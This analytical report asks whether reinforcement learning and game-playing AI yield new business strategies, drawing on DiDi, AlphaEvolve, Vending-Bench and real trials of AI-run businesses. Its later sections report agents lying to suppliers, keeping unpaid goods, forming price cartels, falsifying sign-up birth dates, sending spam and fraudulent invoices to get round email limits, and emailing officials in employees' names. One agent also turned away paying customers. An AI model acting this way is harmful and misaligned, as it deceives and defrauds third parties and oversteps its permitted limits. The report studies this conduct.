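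### How DiDi gained 1.3%

Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe how the ride-hailing company DiDi uses RL to assign drivers to passengers. Every two seconds, the system collects a city's open requests and free drivers, and a conventional matching algorithm pairs them up. RL contributes only an estimate of what a driver can expect to earn later from each location. Leaving out the weights on the different parts, the algorithm scores a possible pairing as

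chance the trip goes ahead × (fare + gain in location value − penalty for a distant pickup)

Suppose a driver can take a $10 trip to a quiet suburb, where drivers earn another $15 by the end of the day, or an $8 trip to the center, where they earn another $20. The suburban trip pays more now, but its total is $25, compared with $28 for the trip to the center.

DiDi tested the system for two weeks in five cities, switching every three hours between it and a method that ignored the future. Drivers' income rose by an average of 1.34%. It rose by 2% in the largest city and 0.1% in one of the two smallest, but fell by 0.7% in the other. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that small cities have too few drivers and riders for planning ahead to make much difference.

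The test may understate the benefit. If the new system sends a driver to a good location just before a switch, the next fare counts toward the old method's results. After DiDi adopted the system throughout one large city, a comparison with other cities showed an improvement of 5.3%. But this figure covers at most two months, starting in late December, and DiDi does not say which measure improved.

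The strength of the old method, which is Rawat's explanation for the small gain, can't be the whole explanation, because that method ignored the future, a weakness RL should fix. Either planning ahead is worth only a few percent in ride-hailing, or assigning one value to each location is too crude to capture more. The lack of a simulator is not a good explanation either, because DiDi has one. The simulated gains in the two largest cities were 4.3% and 1.4%, and the live gains there from a limited version of the system were 2.0% and 1.3%.

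### What each explanation predicts

There are at least eight plausible reasons why the business record looks so different from the record in games.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Firms forbid exploration | Agents do better where mistakes are cheap |
| The agent controls too little | Agents with more freedom find more |
| No faithful simulator exists | Agents make discoveries in business problems that a computer can simulate |
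| The incumbent rule is nearly optimal | Gains are large only over weak incumbents |
| Rivals and customers adapt | Gains shrink as a method spreads, and last where nobody reacts |
| People distrust what they cannot explain | Firms adopt discoveries more readily when they can read and check them |
| Firms keep discoveries secret | Outsiders see odd behavior or profits that they cannot account for |
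| No experts examine the policies | Specialists find new ideas when they study policies already in use |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the small gains may have a different cause from the shortage of new strategies. The gain from Alibaba's bidding agents fell from 35% to 6% when they had to compete with one another, which is some evidence that competition reduces gains.

### Larger gains over weaker methods

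The exceptions to the one-or-two-percent pattern help to separate the explanations.

| System | What the agent controlled | What it replaced | Live gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's ad bidder | Constants in a bidding rule | The same rule with its old constants | 0.17% in performance |
| YouTube recommendations | One of several lists of candidate videos | An earlier version of the same learned system | 0.85% in watch time |
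| DiDi | One term in the matching | Matching that ignored the future | 1.3% in drivers' income |
| Cooling in two buildings | Temperature and equipment settings | A controller with hand-written rules | 9% and 13% of energy |
| Five Shanghai hotels | A choice of three discounts | The hotels' usual pricing | 11.8% in revenue per room |
| New products on Taobao | Part of each product's ranking score | Ranking by predicted clicks | 18% in sales |

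The comparison is rough because these percentages measure different things and a trial in five hotels is much noisier than one with 50 billion ad impressions. Still, the amount of control each agent had does not explain the pattern. The hotel agent could choose only among three discounts, yet its gain was about 70 times that of Meta's agent, which could adjust a couple of dozen constants.

The quality of the old method explains the differences better. YouTube's new system had to beat a sophisticated machine-learning system. Taobao's old ranking considered only how likely people were to click on a product, while the new one also estimated how much the product would sell over its early life. In the cooling trials, the agent saved more in cool weather and when demand was low, because the equipment then had spare capacity and there was more room to improve.

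How much of a process a system controls does limit its gains, as an example from Google shows. AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better computer programs, sped up one piece of the Gemini language model's training software by 23%. According to Google Cloud, this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the piece took up roughly a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast replacement would have saved only about 5%.

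### Why random experiments miss new strategies

If a ban on exploration were the main obstacle, allowing some exploration should help. YouTube let a policy with random choices handle 5% of its traffic, and training on the results raised watch time by only 0.07%. But a simulation by Rawat shows why this kind of exploration may miss the most important strategies.

The simulated shop serves 40 customers one at a time and offers each customer one of six discounts, from 0% to 25%. Customers compare their discount with the shop's average so far, so a shop that has given large discounts loses sales when it goes back to full price.

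The task is to rank six pricing policies using only past records:

- full price
- a fixed 5% discount
- a fixed 10% discount
- a random discount
- whatever earns the most from the current customer
- a policy that an RL method learned from records

The three fixed policies and the short-sighted one pick a random discount 30% of the time. Full price has the highest value, 3.95, and the short-sighted policy has the lowest, 3.61. The learned policy has a value of 3.64, lower than all three fixed policies.

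Rawat then estimated each policy's value from three sets of records, each covering 500 runs of the shop. The method in the table below trains a neural network on the records to predict long-run profit. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put the policies in exactly the right order, and 0 means the order is no better than chance.

| Past records | Rank correlation with true values | Loss from choosing the policy that looked best |
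| --- | --- | --- |
| The short-sighted policy, with 30% random choices | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| A random discount for every customer | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| Seven past policies, one in each run | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Data from random discounts reveal little about how customers would respond to a full-price policy, even though the shop tries every discount on every customer. If the six discounts are evenly spaced, they average 12.5%, and customers come to expect about that much. Under the full-price policy, the shop discounts only when it picks at random, so the average discount is below 4%. An average of 20 random discounts has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so it will almost never fall that low by chance.

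The random records therefore show how people who expect 12.5% off react to full price, but they contain almost nothing about people who are used to full price, who would be a full-price shop's customers. In about 75% of the situations the best policy leads to, the average discount is below the 1st percentile of the random records. As a result, the method underestimated the best policy by 0.23, which is enough to put the policies in the wrong order because the best and worst differ by only 0.34.

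Another method reweights the records so that runs resembling the candidate policy count for more. This also fails, because hardly any run of 40 random discounts resembles a consistent policy. For the full-price policy, the 500 random runs gave about as much information as one and a half relevant runs.

The records of seven past policies worked much better, partly because the seven already included the answer, which was the full-price policy, and three of the other candidates. The simulation therefore shows that variety helps when past policies have already produced the situations that a new one would lead to, but it does not show that a firm can use its records to judge a strategy unlike anything it has tried.

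So a firm may explore every day and still learn nothing about a different way of doing business. To find out what happens when customers stop expecting discounts, our shopkeeper has to stop offering them until they do, and she may lose money in the meantime. Across a market, different firms commit to different strategies for years, which amounts to a long experiment of this kind, but each firm has detailed records only of its own strategy.

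### Video, cooling and chips

Researchers have also applied game-playing methods outside games, which allows a more direct test of the explanations. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, matched its performance at Go and chess without being given the rules. DeepMind then used MuZero to compress video. For each frame, the agent picks a number from 0 to 255 that sets how finely to encode the picture, with the goal of getting the best quality within a target size.

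DeepMind turned this into a contest. For each video and target size, it kept a running average of the agent's past results. It compared each new attempt with that average, first on staying within the size limit and then on quality. An attempt that beat the average counted as a win, and any other counted as a loss. The average thus served as an opponent that improved as the agent did. The agent could also practice on the actual encoder, where bad attempts wasted only computing time.

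Rawat reports that in offline tests, the better of two versions needed 6.3% fewer bits than the standard controller for the same quality. In live use on part of YouTube's traffic, the saving was about 4%. The 6.3% figure is based on a simple comparison of pixels. Under VMAF, a measure designed to reflect what viewers notice, the offline saving was 1.9%.

Video compression met almost every condition found in games, and nobody was competing against the agent or adapting to it. The small gain of only a few percent therefore can't be explained by a missing simulator, a ban on exploration or adaptive rivals. The remaining explanations are that the existing controller was already good and that the agent could choose only one number per frame. AlphaZero also chose one move at a time, but its moves could add up to plans that people had never seen. The choices in video compression may not leave room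 for anything similar.

The cooling trials produced larger gains under much worse conditions. The agent had no simulator and learned from records of how each building had run. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, considering only those it predicted would be safe. If it found none, it handed control back to the old system. The operators switched between the two systems daily for about three months and compared days with similar weather and demand. Ordinary improvements evidently don't require a simulator or much freedom to explore, as long as the old method leaves room for them.

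Chip layout looks the most like a board game. Google's AlphaChip places components on an empty chip one at a time and gets a single score at the end. Its layouts work, and Google has used them in several generations of AI chips. But engineers disagree about whether AlphaChip beats older methods. A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the system and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. An independent comparison using the same chips and equal computing power would do much to settle the disagreement.

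### What AlphaEvolve needs

AlphaEvolve depends on some of the same conditions as game-playing agents, although it isn't one. It works like the searches for ordering formulas; a language model proposes programs, and an automatic test scores them. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that a customer must supply a first program and an evaluator, a script that always gives the same program the same score. The customer therefore has to turn the problem into something like a closed game.

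*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. Much of that work was in mathematics, where one might expect the goal to be clear from the start.

With a good evaluator, the system has produced useful results. Google DeepMind (2025) says the system found a simple rule for assigning tasks to machines in Google's data centers, and that the rule frees up an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. The system also proposed a chip circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean calls the circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

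The circuit is a good candidate for a discovery, but Dean works for the company that made it, and outside chip designers would need to see the design to judge how new it is. AlphaEvolve could also rewrite whole sections of a program, which the video agent could not. The payments company Klarna used it to speed up the training of one of its models. AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, and Klarna's engineers say it found rewrites "no engineer would have tried."

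One result suggests that existing methods are not always close to the best possible. FM Logistic reports a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routes over a method it considered highly optimized. When the task is only to find a short route through many points, with no other constraints, standard methods usually come within a few percent of the best answer. A 10% gain therefore suggests that the warehouse had unusual constraints or that the old method was weaker than the company thought.

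Google selected these customers to advertise a product, so their gains are probably larger than average. The kinds of problems they worked on are more informative than the size of the gains. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe 16 users who worked on tasks such as forecasting demand, planning routes and speeding up software. None of them used AlphaEvolve to set prices, bid against rivals or decide what to sell. A computer can't score these decisions without knowing how other people would respond.

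The chemical company BASF used AlphaEvolve to build a simulator of its supply network, after several earlier attempts had failed. If language models make simulators much easier to build, one obstacle to discovering new strategies will shrink. However, BASF's simulator copies the decisions its staff already make, so it may be a poor guide to decisions they have never made.

The best candidates for new strategies in business come from problems where a computer could calculate the score and the search was free to create a new rule or design. They include the ordering formulas for lost sales, the auctions designed by neural networks and the chip circuit. These cases support the view that new strategies are rare because of a lack of simulators and limited control. Strong incumbents explain more of the variation in the size of gains.

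### Would anyone know about a discovery?

The Go discoveries were made in public, but a firm that found an equally good strategy would have good reason to hide it, so the published record probably misses some. Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus with Noam Brown, founded Strategic Machine to sell their lab's game-solving methods for uses such as business and gaming, and Strategy Robot to sell them for defense. Their customers would gain little by publishing a strategy that works, so a lack of published results is only weak evidence that the methods failed.

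Secrecy is more plausible for some activities than for others. Rivals can see a shop's prices and products, so they would notice a strange and profitable pricing strategy even if they didn't know what produced it, but they can't see the shop's ordering rule or individual bids. Secrecy probably hides the most in trading. Rawat found finance applications only in tests on historical data, and suggests that live experiments there are too costly or risky and that feedback is too slow. That explanation fits healthcare better than trading, since a trading firm can place small orders and see the results within minutes.

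The published gains are also a biased sample. Companies prefer to announce successes, which inflates the average. But almost all the confirmed deployments come from a few giant technology companies, which tend to have strong existing methods and enough data to detect a gain of 0.2%. A smaller firm might gain 10% over a crude rule and never publish the result. The figure of one or two percent therefore describes RL's gains at companies like Google, Meta and DiDi, and may be too low for an ordinary business. Gains estimated from simulations and historical data, without a live comparison, deserve much less weight. Rawat finds that these range from tens of percent to more than 100%.

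Some discoveries may also have gone unnoticed in systems that firms already use. DiDi's agent learned a map of how much each location is worth to a driver, and some places very close together have very different values. Experienced drivers may already know about these differences, or some may be new to them. Researchers could find out by asking drivers to rank the same locations, much as grandmasters were tested on AlphaZero's ideas. Go players studied AI moves because they wanted to win, but few people outside DiDi have the access or the motive to study its dispatcher.

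As another explanation, Andrulis and colleagues argued in 2020 that deep RL has the potential to find superhuman strategies in real applications but lacks experts' trust, because they can't understand what the agents do. The hotel chain provides some evidence for this. Its designers had the agent recommend a single average discount because managers would not act on a room allocation they couldn't explain, so distrust was one reason the agent controlled so little. AlphaEvolve avoids part of the problem because its output is a program that engineers can read and test.

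### What business schools expected

In 2019, soon after AI agents first won at complex video games, the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge's *Why AI’s Video Game Supremacy Matters for Managers* asked whether AI might soon design and carry out business strategy better than people. It expected this to take a long time, partly because AlphaStar had seen more of the map at once than a human can, and such a clear view would be harder to get in business. That forecast has held up well for RL agents, which still have little information about what their rivals or customers are thinking.

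IMD's *Is OpenAI the future of artificial intelligence?*, apparently from 2018, was more hopeful. It noted that the team game Dota 2 requires collaboration, long-term planning and decisions with incomplete information, and that most business tasks, such as product launches and negotiations, do too. It predicted that such AI systems would one day form an "unbeatable combination" with good managers.

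IMD compared business with Dota 2 on the features that make the game hard for a player, but an agent could learn it because of other features, mainly easily repeated practice and a clear winner. RL has spread to decisions that firms make thousands of times a day and whose results they can measure soon afterward, such as which driver to send or how much stock to order. The deployments that Rawat confirmed include no negotiations and no product launches, which happen only once for a given product.

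## Do agents that do well in games and simulated shops do well in real businesses?

The same language model can play poker and run a shop, so skill at one might carry over to the other. Practice at games has made small models better at mathematics, but in one experiment it made them worse at using an online store. Much larger models now make thousands of dollars a year in a simulated vending business. In two recent trials where models had to start real businesses, none made a profit.

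### Training on games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions unrelated to the games, mostly in mathematics and science. One model's average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7%.

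Some habits of reasoning seem to have carried over from games to math. Late in training, the model worked through possible cases one at a time in 72% of its games and 71% of its math solutions. It calculated expected values (the average payoff of each choice) in 78% of games but only 28% of math solutions.

The model may have learned less from the games than its scores suggest. It started as a raw text predictor, not yet trained to follow instructions. Against a fixed opponent at six games, it won 19% of the time before self-play and 60% afterward, but an instruction-trained model won 58% without self-play. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to answer in an orderly way. Another model, which already had a lot of training in reasoning, improved only from 60.4% to 61.8% on the question sets. Commercial agents have had such training too, so they probably have less to gain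 from simple games.

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the self-play training, with mixed results. The model's score on one math test rose from about 24% to 42%, but its score on a school math contest fell from 50% to 45%. In the original experiment, the contest score had risen from 42% to 62%.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a model on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They tested it in WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to find a product that fits a customer's request. After the Sokoban training, the model's success rate in the store fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. It had learned to use the store only shortly before, in 20 steps of training, and the puzzles probably overwrote some of that skill. A version that had first studied examples from several tasks, including the store, fell only from 38.3% to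 34.0%.

But an earlier project, lmgame-Bench, reported that training on Sokoban or Tetris improved performance in the same store, according to *GlyphBench* (2026). Whether a game helps or hurts evidently depends on the model and how it is trained.

A game that resembles business may not be better practice for it, since resemblance has so far been a poor guide to which training helps. In Liu, Guan and colleagues' experiments, training on the abstract box puzzle preserved other skills better than training on realistic household chores. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) compared the changes that training on different games made inside a model. The similarity of those changes was almost no help in predicting whether training on one game would improve performance at another.

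### Training on economics

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,800 economics problems, covering topics such as repeated games and common biases, and then tested it on games. On 300 new problems, the number of correct answers rose from 145 to 186.

The researchers then had the model play ten simple games against itself, 20 times each. It reached an equilibrium in 69% of attempts, up from 59% before the training. In the one game about two competing firms, it reached an equilibrium in 3 of 20 attempts before the training and 2 of 20 afterward.

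Reaching an equilibrium is also a strange measure of business skill. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The only equilibrium is mutual betrayal, which the trained model reached every time. This gets a perfect score on the test, but two shops that behaved this way would earn less than two that cooperated.

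Winning against another model is a better measure. The trained model won 56 of 100 games against a fixed opponent, up from 49 before training. The standard error of that difference is about 7 games, so the improvement could easily be luck.

### Chess and poker experts

Economists have run similar tests on people who are very good at games. One test uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. Suppose the first player can stop and take $4, leaving $1 for the other. If she passes, the second player can stop and take $8, leaving $2, and the amounts double with each pass. If nobody stops within six turns, the first player gets $256 and the second gets $64.

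The second player would do better to stop on the last turn and take $128. Expecting this, the first player should stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. In equilibrium, the first player stops on the first turn, and the two players get $5 in total instead of the $320 they could have had.

Chess players practice this kind of backward reasoning for years. *Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped on the first turn, as did every grandmaster, while most people in earlier experiments had passed. But *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2011) found that world-class chess players almost never stopped on the first turn.

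Levitt, List and Sadoff also had the chess players race to 100, a game in which two people take turns adding a small number to a running total. If each can add 1 to 9, whoever reaches 90 can force a win, so players should aim for 80 before that, and so on. Many of the chess players worked this out, but doing well in the race did not predict what they did in the centipede game.

The difference makes sense because the race is a zero-sum game with a right answer, like chess, while the centipede game requires players to judge whom to trust, which skill at calculating doesn't help them do. Stopping at once in the centipede game is wise only if the other player is about to stop too, and passing often earns people more.

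Poker professionals' skill has not carried over even to simple zero-sum games. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) asked poker, bridge and soccer professionals, as well as students, to play laboratory games where the best strategy is to mix choices at random in fixed proportions. Poker requires a similar skill, because good players have to bluff at the right rate. None of the groups came close to the best proportions overall. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that the professionals could not apply what they knew in an unfamiliar setting.

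These results show that someone can be among the best in the world at a game and still perform like a beginner at a task that seems to need the same skill. They are only suggestive for AI, because people and language models learn differently.

### A year with a vending machine

A simulated business is a more direct test. *Vending-Bench 2* gives a language model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It was built by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. The agent finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and moves goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on things like price, weather and season. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

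Andon Labs made this version harder than the original by adding problems it had encountered with real machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. An agent sends and receives 3,000 to 6,000 messages over the year, so it also has to remember what it was doing.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported new results in late September. The table combines them with some results from the public leaderboard, and each figure is an average of five or six runs.

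| Model | Company | Money at the end of the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $3,887 |

Small differences in the table mean little. The leaderboard's margin for Claude Opus 5 is $2,094 either way, much larger than the model's lead over Opus 4.7. Progress has been fast, though. Grok 4.3, a predecessor of Grok 4.7, ended the year with only $35.

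The scores also leave out the cost of running the models. A simulated year costs $810 to run with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs cuts Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. The best model made about a quarter of that. Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 rather than having a person run the machine, so the true gap could be quite different.

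Vending-Bench 2 lies between a closed game and a real shop. The agent can write anything it likes in an email and does not know how customers will respond to a price. But the simulator defines everything that can happen, the score is clear, and nobody loses real money in a bad run. The agent also gets a working business, with a machine in a fixed spot near customers and instructions to stock popular products. Someone starting a real company has to find out what to sell and who might want it.

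Andon Labs finds that the best models tend to work steadily all year and to get good prices, either by negotiating hard with suppliers or by finding better ones. Any experienced vending operator would recognize this as competent shopkeeping.

### Invented quotes and price cartels

Some agents got their good prices by lying to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that an earlier distributor had charged it about a fifth less than it had really paid. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and got the lower price.

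Models often misremember figures, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers too. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers and refused most refund requests.

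In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also tried to become its rivals' wholesaler.

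These agents could make explicit deals, unlike the Q-learning sellers that kept prices high without communicating. Their successors vary in behavior. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, considered collusion about 30 times in the arena and rejected it every time.

None of this conduct is a new strategy, even where it surprised Andon Labs:

- **Did specialists know it already?** Traders have long bluffed about rival offers, fixed prices and cheated on the deal afterward. Adam Smith was already complaining in 1776 about merchants who conspire to raise prices.
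- **Did it beat a fair opponent?** Some of the lies won discounts, but from simulated suppliers. A real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice, or remember the lie next year. No human operator has competed under the same conditions.
- **Did it depend on a flaw in the scoring?** Probably in part. The instructions tell the agent that only its final bank balance counts. Lawsuits, fines and a bad reputation matter only as far as the simulator includes them, and price-fixing is illegal in most countries.

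Dishonesty was not necessary for a high score either. GPT-6 Astra has the best average of all, and Andon Labs says it never lied.

The agents might also behave differently with real money. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that it is unclear whether the models realize they are in an experiment. An agent that takes the vending machine for a game might bluff in ways it would not in a business it believed was real, just as a person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work.

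### Fifteen real businesses

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, tests AI models by having them start real businesses from their own ideas. Three models launched five businesses each. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The agents could not contact strangers who had not asked to hear from them. They had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and sell something that customers could not simply get from a chatbot.

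The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. Its advertising came to just $65 for each business, and it would not agree to websites' terms of service for any of them. It also turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour rule very strictly. Andon Labs concluded that Astra won by working out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that Astra's judgment was based more on pessimism than on data.

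Astra's pessimism was nevertheless correct for those 77 hours, because a business that spent nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all 15. But Astra learned very little about whether anyone wanted its products. An agent judged on three days of profit has almost no reason to explore, since it has no time left to use what it learns.

Claude Fable 5.2 behaved more like an entrepreneur. Its businesses included same-day funeral programs, which brought in $338, and energy-code reports for builders, which brought in $316. It also sold translations and something for Christmas called Santa Picked Up. Fable's better-selling ideas were sensible but not especially new, since other businesses already sell things like funeral programs and translations.

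Gemini 4 Neon needed less human help than the others but was less careful. It entered false birth dates on two sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date.

### What can 77 hours show?

The trial shows that a language model can set up a company, build a website, buy advertising and get strangers to pay for something within a few days. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, so the customers were probably not friends of the researchers. But these models could not make a profit right away under the trial's rules.

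The three-day trial was too short to show whether any of the businesses would have become profitable. The one selling energy-code reports made four sales at an average of $79 and lost $134, so it must have spent about $450, or $112 per sale. It would keep losing money if most of that was advertising it had to buy again for every customer, but later sales might have made a profit if a good part of it paid for setting up the business.

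Advertising also takes practice. According to Faisal, 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. Fable made eleven sales, which at that rate implies about 650 clicks. With so few sales, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3%, which is still below 4%.

If 4% of the same clicks had led to sales, Fable would have made about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue. Its five businesses spent about $1,710, so they would still have lost about $70, even before paying to deliver the extra orders. These figures exclude the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs has not published. Some models cost hundreds of dollars to run in the vending simulation.

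The trial did not give a group of people $1,000 each and the same rules, so it doesn't show how the agents compare with human founders, few of whom would expect a profit in their first 77 hours. It also began less than four weeks before Christmas, which may have helped a business with a Santa theme and hurt others.

The order of the three models is a little more reliable than the number of sales suggests. Astra's business lost less than Fable's in 21 of the 25 possible pairings of their businesses. But this only confirms that Astra spent less. Over a year, the model that had learned how to sell might well overtake it.

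### Seven models with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes an earlier trial that went worse. Seven models each got $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours, with instructions to make as much money as they could, starting immediately. They had far fewer rules than the agents in Andon Labs' trial.

The seven agents had no revenue apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They spent about $360 of their money, and running the models cost another $2,800. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

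Several of the others turned to spam. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and sent them advertisements for a résumé service. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails in total. When Qwen 3.8, an Alibaba model, reached the limits on its email accounts, it began sending invoices instead, because the payment company would deliver them. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and canceled the invoices.

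Sending unwanted invoices is an old kind of fraud, though it might count as creative, and it raised no money. As in the vending simulation, an instruction to maximize money led some agents to treat rules and limits as obstacles.

The trial helps to explain why success in the simulation did not carry over. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $9,000 with the simulated machine, and Grok 4.5 made more than $3,000. In the real trial, the agents had to find customers, and skill at pricing and ordering was of little use without them. The seven agents' paid ads appeared only 76 times, and their sites together got 11 genuine visitors.

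Andon Labs' agents bought enough advertising to get visitors and still lost money, so a lack of customers cannot explain everything. Selling an unfamiliar product to strangers is also harder than selling cold drinks on a busy street.

### A café, a store and office vending machines

Andon Labs has also had agents run businesses with a physical location, where finding customers is easier. It signed a lease for a café in Stockholm and handed the business to an agent named Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,660, in its first two weeks.

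That figure is revenue, and the café also had to pay two baristas, buy ingredients and cover a $13,000 deposit, so it could have made a large loss that fortnight. Some of its revenue also came from unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 free coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. A café that gets international press for having an AI manager can attract customers and sponsors that an ordinary café could not.

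Mona handled the paperwork and hiring well. Within days it had made a list of permits, posted job advertisements and interviewed applicants. It was much worse at ordering. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to buy emergency supplies from a grocery service. It placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also sent emails to city officials in the names of two employees.

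The ordering mistakes are informative because ordering is a large part of Vending-Bench. In the simulation, goods go into storage automatically, and the machine can sell every product. In a real café, the agent can't see the kitchen, and no program checks whether an order for eggs makes sense.

The café followed a San Francisco retail store run by an agent named Luna. Before that, Andon Labs had placed real vending machines in offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven, mostly at AI companies, where agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and staff restocked the machines for a fee. AI company employees are unusual customers, and some may have been more interested in testing the agent than in buying snacks. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists poor long-term planning and vulnerability to manipulation among the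 problems Andon Labs encountered in these real businesses.

These projects had no human operator running the same store, café or machines for a fair comparison. They are a good source of examples, but we can't use them to judge how well the agents performed.

### Do the rankings match?

Even agents that lose money could provide evidence that simulations predict real performance, if the agents that did best in simulation also did best in real businesses. The published results allow only a few such comparisons.

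Solo and competitive results in the vending simulation agree fairly well. On its own, GPT-6 Sol did better than Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, and it won three of their four arena games. Competition reduced its average balance from $14,428 to $10,530. Grok's and Opus's balances also fell, and the two models finished within $200 of each other. Some agreement is unsurprising, though, because these are two versions of the same simulation.

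The models' ranking in the vending machine simulation matched their successors' ranking in the 15 real businesses by profit, but not by sales. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by about $10,000 in the simulation, and Astra's successor also finished ahead of Fable's on profit in the real trial. However, Fable's successor made 11 sales and Astra's made none. This is only one pair of models, and the two rankings would match half the time by chance.

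Models' rankings can change even within one simulated business task. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) had five smaller models play a chief executive who moves money between divisions after hearing conflicting advice. The models that did best on the easy cases tended to do worst on the most difficult ones (the rank correlation, calculated from the reported scores, is −0.6). This could be noise, because there were only 13 cases and each model tried each case once.

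Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch does research rather than running shops, but the result shows that a model can lead on test scores and still fall short in practice.

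The most relevant comparison would be between models' results in business and their results in games like chess and poker. Kaggle's Game Arena, a public series of contests between language models, could supply the game rankings. The same version of each model would have to appear in both sets of results, which is difficult when companies replace their models every few months.

Having few models to compare would also be a problem. With five models, the two rankings would have to match perfectly to pass the usual test of statistical significance. With eight, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.74. Models from the same company share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

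Models that play chess well might also run shops well because they are more capable in general. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare models that differ at chess but are about equally good at other tasks, and check whether the better chess players also run shops better.

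## How much should a game result change a forecast about business?

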